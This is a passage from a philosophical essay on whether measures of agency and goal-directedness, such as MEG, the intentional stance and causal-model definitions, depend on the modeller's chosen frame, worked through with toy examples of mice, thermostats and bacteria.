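Philosophers of causation have faced the same problem for longer. James Woodward judges variables by how well they help us discover causes. He recommends, for example, variables that someone could change by a well-defined intervention and independently of one another. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) say in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. But they hold that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables."

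In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Either rock would break it, but Suzy's gets there first. The simplest model has three variables, for whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws and whether the bottle shatters. The two throws play identical roles in it, so the definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl counts both as causes. A larger model adds variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle. In this model only Suzy's throw is a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit, Billy's throw makes no difference.

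Halpern and Hitchcock don't conclude that any choice of variables is as good as any other. They suggest several checks:

- Keep adding variables. If the verdict eventually stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model where it settled.
- Give each variable enough values. If only a hard push opens a door but any push sets off the alarm, a variable for the push needs three values, not two.
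- Avoid logically connected variables. Nobody can intervene to make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello".
- Separate events that happen at different times. Suppose a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a fire in May, and will start a fire if he goes. With a single variable for "fire", he camps only if there is no fire, and there is a fire only if he camps, so the equations have no solution.

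The check on adding variables shows why leaving out the cheese's position was a mistake. Including the position changes the flawless mouse's score, but then adding the cheese's colour would not. However, this check doesn't stop MEG from attributing trivial goals. Once utility can depend on the cell where the mouse ends up, the mouse that always turns left keeps its maximum score however many variables we add, so we would still conclude that it wants to be on the left.

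Even the right variables and equations don't always determine what counts as a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. The equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Most people call the lightning a cause of the fire, but they don't call the antidote a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by also ranking situations by how normal they are, and admit that this gives the modeller even more freedom. The ranking resembles the baseline in an agency measure, since both specify what would ordinarily happen.

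### Learning a tolerance from past cases

Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, point out that the variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions, which limits how useful Woodward's advice is. Their method requires the modeller to list the possible interventions.

Soares and colleagues' naturalness assumption is about what a weak link in the data may hide. Despite its name, it isn't a criterion for choosing variables. For example, a trait might make an outcome more likely in people with a hidden condition and less likely, by the same amount, in everyone else, so that the data show no link between the trait and the outcome. Soares and colleagues assume that such near-perfect cancellation is unusual, so a weak observed link limits how strong the hidden ones can be. The method learns this limit from randomised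 trials in similar settings, so the modeller doesn't set it by hand.

They tested the method on three psychology experiments on how a question's wording affects people's answers. They used trials at other sites to set the limits, then estimated the effect among online volunteers from data in which they had deliberately biased who saw which wording. Without such an assumption, the interval for the effect is 1 wide. With learned limits, the average width was 0.46, and 90% of the intervals contained the estimate from the actual trial. When they treated the restrictions as exact, the average width fell to 0.19, but only 44% of the intervals contained that estimate. When they used the prior alone, the average width was 0.90.

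Learning from past cases therefore did much better than fixing the tolerance in advance. The tolerances that closure and natural latents need could perhaps be learned from past cases too, but only if somebody knows the right answers in those cases. Programs trained on a known reward could supply some such cases. It is harder to see how thermostats and bacteria could, because people disagree about the right answers for them.

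### The system's own grouping

We could ask which grouping the system itself uses, rather than which one suits an observer. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, distinguish an observer's summary of a system from variables that the system generates by compressing its own details, a process they call internal coarse-graining. In their account, an agent's compressed variables must also constrain those details. They call this downward causation, meaning that the system's organisation limits what its parts do, without any new physical force. The constraints must also come from the system's own activity, not from a designer.

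*E. coli* bacteria turn down their respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of running out of oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relationship between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response.

| System | Compresses its own details | Compressed or large-scale variables constrain the details | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
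| Variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes data into a few numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Watt governor, whose spinning arms control a steam engine's valve | No | Yes | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No, because its objective comes from outside |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |

Some groupings of this kind seem to be facts about the system. The thermostat's switch responds to 18 degrees as it does to 19, and to 20 as it does to 21. Anyone can confirm this by changing the temperature from 18 to 19 and seeing that the heater stays on. The grouping is also closed. Horibe and Suzuki describe something similar in cells, where the rules by which molecules interact determine which differences between them have any effect.

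But the result depends on which component we examine. If the thermostat also has a display that shows the exact temperature, the display distinguishes all four states, while the switch distinguishes only two. Which grouping belongs to the thermostat depends on whether we count the display as part of it, and whether we count showing a temperature as something the thermostat does.

The level of detail matters too. Horibe and Suzuki say that the Watt governor doesn't compress anything, because its arms are directly coupled to the engine. That is reasonable if the description starts with the engine's speed, but if it starts with the steam molecules, the angle of the arms summarises the motion of very many of them in one number. The governor would then have both halves of the loop, and only its designed purpose would keep it from being an agent.

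Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge part of this problem. They say observers must "discover" the variables in a system's architecture, though they think finding a mechanism is different from merely describing statistics. They also concede that their proposed measurements, which include effective information and computational closure, "remain external evaluations". Effective information requires a set of weights, and closure requires a most detailed level, so anyone who uses them to detect internal compression must first choose a frame.

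Their test for self-generated constraints has a similar weakness. They propose changing the environment and checking whether the system reorganises to maintain itself in ways that no fixed observer's model predicts. A more complete model might predict the reorganisation, and they accept that an observer could in theory model the entire mechanism. They reply that an agent differs from a designed system in how its constraints arose, not in whether someone can predict it. If so, a failed prediction isn't good evidence of agency, since it may only show that the observer's set of models was too small.

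## Does dependence on the modeller undermine the measures?

Every attempt so far to find the right frame in the system itself has needed a frame to start from. Abel and colleagues argue in four steps that no account of agency can avoid this.

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
2. To check for these properties, an observer has to commit to a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting.
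3. The system doesn't settle these commitments, and different ones can give different answers.
4. Any measurement of agency is therefore relative to a frame.

Of the four properties, the boundary is the easiest to accept as dependent on the modeller. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. But moving the boundary may only change which system we are describing. A suitcase weighs more with a coat in it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary might differ from the other properties in this way, so they base their argument on all four.

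For the source of action, they contrast a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down with a bird that flaps its wings. They say that identifying the source in a causal model depends entirely on the choice of variables. "Entirely" is too strong, because experiments can show that a labelling is wrong for a given list of variables. Experiments showed this for the model that treated the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its environment.

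Goals do seem to need an outside principle, because an observer can always say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock. But the verdict need not change with the principle. A mouse that moves by coin flip gets a MEG of zero for every class of utility functions, as long as the baseline is uniform guessing.

The case for adaptivity is similar. A fixed rule that turns each input into an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does. The stuck thermostat changes neither its output nor its rule, so it is not adaptive by either standard.

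Agency may not vary with the frame even if each property does, because it requires all four properties at once. The device that alternates between left and right by following a clock is an example. If the clock is outside the device, the device responds to an input, but the clock drives it, so it isn't the source of its own actions. If the clock is inside, the device drives itself but has no input to respond to. Both properties change with the boundary, but the device fails the definition either way.

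Abel and colleagues word their supporting claims cautiously, with phrases such as "nearly all agents" and "many" systems, and leave a formal proof to later work. Their conclusion is convincing if it means that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without choosing a frame. If it means that the answer changes with the frame, it holds for many systems but not all.

They also call the commitments arbitrary, yet they propose comparing principles for choosing among them, such as predictive power. If one principle could be shown to be better than the others, the choice of commitments would not be arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

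### Relative but not subjective

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and hold that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score reflects only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to describe it. But a relation can be a matter of fact, as velocity is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the ground. Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert between the two figures by adding or subtracting 100 km/h. Observers on the train and on the ground also agree about some things without converting, such as whether two passengers collide.

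MEG has rules like this for some changes of frame but not for others.

| Change of frame | Old score | New score | Can we work out the new score from the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats to bits | 0.19 | 0.28 | Yes, divide by 0.69 |
| Double the utilities | 0.19 | 0.19 | Yes, it stays the same |
| Replace the uniform baseline with one that drifts to the cheese 70% of the time | 0.19 | 0.03 or 0.53 | No, we need the policy |
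| Stop goals from depending on the cheese's position | 0.69 | 0 or 0.69 | No, we need the policy |
| Let goals depend on it again | 0 | 0 or 0.69 | No, we need data on the cheese's position |

In the third row, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time and one that goes 20% of the time both score 0.19 at first, but their scores differ under the new baseline. In the fourth, the score of a mouse that always finds the cheese drops to 0, while that of a mouse that always turns left stays at 0.69. In the last row, a mouse that follows the cheese and one that flips a coin look identical if we record only where they end up. A modeller with the detailed record can work out the score for the cruder record, but a modeller with only the cruder record can't work out the score for the detailed one, so these scores don't convert in both directions as velocities do.

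So the comparison with velocity is only partly right. Anyone who uses the same policy and the same frame will compute the same MEG, even if their beliefs about mice differ. But someone with a different frame can do little with a published score unless the policy is published too. Quantities that stay the same in every frame would help, and Jiang's analysis provides some that stay the same when the boundary changes.

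Agreement within a frame is valuable because not every measure of agency has it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates AI systems on seven dimensions. Each of its six assessments is one person's judgement, and one of those people developed the system they assessed. Nobody yet knows how closely a second rater would agree. By the paper's own account, the dimensions also closely track the designs of current AI agents, so a high score may partly reflect that match.

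### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is really in the data and when it is only in the observer's mind. He uses pictures made of 900 dots. A program prints the dots in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, then adds random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

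Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the bars. We then have to list the dots that break the pattern, which takes roughly the following number of bits.

| Dots that noise has flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Total | Shorter than 900? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | Yes |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | Yes |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | Yes |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | No |

MEG measures nearly the same saving. Knowing that the 80% mouse wants cheese saves 0.28 bits per move compared with listing its moves. If the goal takes 20 bits to state, the pattern is real by Dennett's test once the record is longer than about 72 moves.

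On this view, observers choose among patterns they didn't create. Dennett imagines two people who attribute different beliefs and desires to the same woman. Their predictions of her behaviour mostly agree but sometimes differ, for example on whether she will order steak or lobster. If both do much better than chance in the long run, both have found a real pattern, and there may be no further fact about which set of beliefs and desires is hers.

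The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures and convert exactly. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations can make different predictions. He doesn't think that every interpretation works, however. Some, like astrology, predict poorly and need increasingly far-fetched stories to explain away their failures.

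In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* raises the worry that people would then be believers relative to us but not relative to the Martians, because the intentional stance would not improve the Martians' predictions. Dennett replies that Martians who saw only the particular movements would miss what different ways of placing the same order have in common. A broker who orders 500 shares could have used countless other finger movements or vocal sounds to place the order, and the market would have moved in the same way. Dennett holds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is objective. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* interprets him as denying that there is an observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, while accepting that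 there is an objective fact about how well the stance models it for a given observer.

Whether the Martians' knowledge affects a measure depends on the baseline. MEG always compares predictions based on the goal with uniform guessing, so a Martian and a human would both compute 0.19 nats for the 80% mouse. If the baseline were instead each observer's best prediction without goals, a Martian who foresees every move would do 0.50 nats worse by relying on the goal, while a human who can only guess would do 0.19 nats better.

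### Intrinsic features and home-made norms

The philosopher John Searle would require more than a useful pattern. He separates intrinsic features, which things have regardless of observers, from observer-relative ones. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one. Searle counts human beliefs and desires as intrinsic, but thinks we only speak as if a thermostat had them. If he is right, a system could score high on predictability whether or not it has intrinsic beliefs and desires.

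Goals could be intrinsic in Searle's sense even though measuring them requires choices. A screwdriver's mass is intrinsic, yet weighing it requires a unit and a decision about whether to include the case. People can also be wrong about observer-relative facts, as someone who denies that a banknote is money is. To use Searle's distinction against a measure, we need a separate account of which goals are intrinsic.

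*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) offers one. Abel and colleagues take their definition largely from this paper, but the original is more demanding. It requires an agent to define its own individuality and to act on norms that arise from its own organisation. A bacterium, for example, has to keep its metabolism going or it ceases to exist, so some conditions are good or bad for it whatever an observer thinks. It can fail to meet this norm, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics.

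| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming along a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that individuality can't always come from an observer. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to mark out the first, and so on. This is a problem for the view that observers bring agents into existence, but not for the claim that scores are relative to frames, because a biologist can draw a boundary around a bacterium without anyone first drawing one around the biologist.

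In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues identify an individual as a network of processes, each of which depends on others and would run down if isolated. This restricts the modeller, who can't simply declare that a lamp and a desk form an individual. But someone still has to list the processes and decide how much dependence is enough. The definition also allows several such networks to overlap, including metabolic, neural and social ones, and their norms can conflict. For example, a damaged cell that destroys itself fails as a self-maintaining cell but may help to maintain the animal.

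Another choice concerns what it means to be an active source. In their equations, an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. They admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a condition or as another interacting variable. A cell comes out as the active party if we treat its permeability as a condition it controls, but the asymmetry disappears from the equations if we treat permeability as another variable in a two-way exchange. They want a definition that anyone could apply almost automatically to unlabelled equations, and they say that theirs doesn't yet allow this. In a recent restatement, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still understands agency as autonomous organisation, in systems from protocells to humans.

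Even a finished version would not replace every measure. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count a system as an agent if it only follows norms imposed from outside, as a program that maximises a fixed function does. A chess program could therefore get a high MEG for winning and still not be an agent by their definition. Anyone worried about what the program will do next has reason to care about its MEG, whether or not they consider it an agent.

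### When can we interpret a system as an agent?

Some researchers ask when we can consistently treat a system as an agent, leaving aside what an agent really is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) starts with a system's complete behaviour, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment with a condition for success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

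They show that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, all behaviour is equally good. They also show that a system's behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour in some environment if and only if the system is deterministic.

- Random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours. If the mixture is optimal, so is each part of it, so the mixture can't be the only optimum.
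- For deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment where the first departure from it destroys all hope of success.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of no-go theorem. We can't recognise agents by looking for behaviour that is optimal for something, because even a deterministic rock's behaviour meets that condition. They say that this challenges behavioural tests such as the one that compares agents with devices. Giving more weight to simpler goals, as described earlier, partly meets the challenge. But their own framework has no way to rank interpretations, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits of an agent's memory and reasoning.

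The observer also has to decide how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it ends up in room X, and if it fails, it ends up in room Y, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. The agent should choose B, which guarantees at least one success because the agent has already succeeded if it is in X. Choosing A would leave the chance at 90%.

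An observer who looks only at the second step would conclude that the agent is 90% sure of being in X and that B is a mistake. To make sense of B, the observer has to attribute to the agent the beliefs it would have if it had not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues prove that this way of updating is always permissible when the agent has no limits on its reasoning.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes this approach, which uses only behaviour, from work that interprets a system's internal state. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) is an example of the latter. A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose state the agent can't observe directly. Biehl and Virgo assign a belief to each internal state and require that these beliefs change according to Bayes' rule and that the system act optimally on them.

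The Bayesian requirement lets a system's structure rule out some interpretations, but more than one can remain. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely at first. A device that stores only the last flip can't be learning which way the coin leans, because the probability that it leans towards heads should be 80% after one head and 94% after two, and the device is in the same state both times. A device that counts heads minus tails can represent the odds, because each extra head multiplies them by 4. But the same device also fits a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, where each extra head multiplies the odds by 9.

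Goals work in a similar way in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. The observer picks a set of good states, and the system counts as a regulator if that set contains a group of states that the system never leaves. The thermostat described earlier switches its room between 18 and 20 degrees, or between 19 and 21. We can interpret it as keeping the room between 19 and 21, provided that the room starts at 19 or 21. We can't interpret it as keeping the room at 20 or above, because the room never stays there. We can also interpret it as keeping the room between 18 and 21, but this is trivial because the room is never outside that range. The paper's theorem guarantees that an observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to any regulator, though these may be trivial too. The observer chooses the goal, but an interpretation is only possible if the system behaves with the right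 regularities.

### Looking at the mechanism

Since behaviour fits so many interpretations, examining a system's internals might help settle which is correct. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares a witness with a recording of testimony. Both produce the same words, but only the witness is governed by the norms of giving testimony. This is a good reason not to rely on one stretch of behaviour, but a weaker reason to give up on behavioural evidence, because a lawyer could expose the recording by asking a new question. The paper also predicts that imitations of agency will break down in unfamiliar situations and under adversarial pressure.

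Looking inside a system also requires choosing which parts to examine and what would count as a goal there. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different mechanisms can underlie the same goal, so finding the mechanism in a mouse doesn't tell us what to look for in a language model. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. A perfect readout of its brain would show "yellow", and we would have to look at its surroundings to know that it had learned to find cheese.

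They tested the idea by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that goals aren't directly encoded in networks, though they acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the result. Reading raw weights may also be an unnecessarily hard test, because renumbering a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing what the network does. Decoders that read a network's activity have done better, including the one that recovered about 70% of a language model's map.

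MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Someone would still have to choose the class of utility functions, and that class could again include trivial goals. A language model's hidden states carry information about the words it has already written, so a goal about hidden states can amount to a goal of producing exactly those words.

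Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations without first attributing goals to them. This avoids choosing a utility function, but someone still has to choose which situations to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that simulations based on how people use AI agents today may not be relevant later.

### What a worked example can prove

The models of mice and thermostats in these arguments can refute general claims, even though they are tiny and the modeller picks every detail, because a claim about every frame is false if it fails in one.

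| Claim | What one computed case can do |
|---|---|
| Changing the baseline never changes which of two systems scores higher | Refute it |
| No frame gives this system a score above zero | Refute it |
| Some frame gives this system a score above zero | Prove it |
| Rescaling the utilities never changes the score | Refute it if false, but not prove it |
| This system is an agent | Neither, without an argument for the frame |

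Leike and Hutter rigged a legitimate prior so that AIXI scored near zero. This one example was enough to show that AIXI's top ranking depends on the prior's weights.

A counterexample works only if the definition covers it. The thermostat that passed a test for agency when its modeller merged 19 and 20 degrees would refute a definition meant to hold at every level of description, but not one that applies at a stated level, such as the definition by Hafez and colleagues. People also have to agree on the right verdict, as they do for coin flips but not for thermostats. A defender can also accept the surprising result, as MacDermott and colleagues do when a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it.

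A favourable frame can't establish that something is an agent. McGregor and colleagues proved that any deterministic system is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment. We are equally likely to find such an environment whether or not the system is an agent, so finding one is not evidence either way.

A high score can be evidence if the modeller chose the frame beforehand. A mouse that moves at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the cheese ten times in a row, if we decide in advance to test for cheese. But if we try 100 goals and report the best, the chance that at least one fits perfectly by luck could be almost 10%.

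### Running every defensible frame

Psychologists and statisticians face a similar problem when they analyse data. They decide which participants to exclude, how to group answers and which variables to control for, and each choice can change the result. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Trying a range of priors for the gridworld, as we did earlier, is a version of this idea for a single input.

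We can apply it to agency by comparing the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time with the mouse that goes half the time. Suppose we are unsure which baseline to use, whether to list "stay put" as an action, and whether doing worse than the baseline should make a score negative. These three choices give eight frames. Each cell below shows the 80% mouse's score first. Staying put counts as missing the cheese, and the drifting baseline divides its misses equally among the other actions.

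| Baseline | Actions | Unsigned scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Left, right | 0.19 and 0 | 0.19 and 0 |
| Uniform | Left, right, stay put | 0.46 and 0.06 | 0.46 and 0.06 |
| Drifts to the cheese 70% of the time | Left, right | 0.03 and 0.09 | 0.03 and −0.09 |
| Drifts to the cheese 70% of the time | Left, right, stay put | 0.03 and 0.09 | 0.03 and −0.09 |

The 80% mouse scores higher in six of the eight frames. Adding an action changes some scores but never the order. In the other two frames the order reverses, as described earlier, which happens only when a frame uses both the drifting baseline and unsigned scores. A critic of the ranking can therefore focus on those two choices.

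"Six out of eight" depends on which baselines and scores we include, so we shouldn't read it as a 75% probability. If we add a baseline that drifts to the cheese 75% of the time, the 80% mouse comes out ahead in eight of twelve frames, or 67%, even though the mice haven't changed. If we instead drop unsigned scores, because they can't tell seeking cheese from avoiding it, the 80% mouse comes out ahead in every frame.

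So someone has to decide which frames are defensible, and that choice can determine the result. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score in some frames, so if we allow every frame, the range of results is almost uninformative. If we allow only a few, their agreement may just reflect how similar they are. There are arguments for some exclusions. For instance, natural latents might narrow the choice of variables, and we can reject a frame in which a fair coin counts as pursuing a goal. But excluding frames because they give the wrong answer about thermostats would build the disputed answer into the method.

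A multiverse also covers only the frames that somebody thought of. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. One sees the other move away from it, which may mean that the other mouse has a poor sense of smell or that it is bluffing. A modeller who treats the mouse that moved away as part of the environment could run many frames without considering the bluff.
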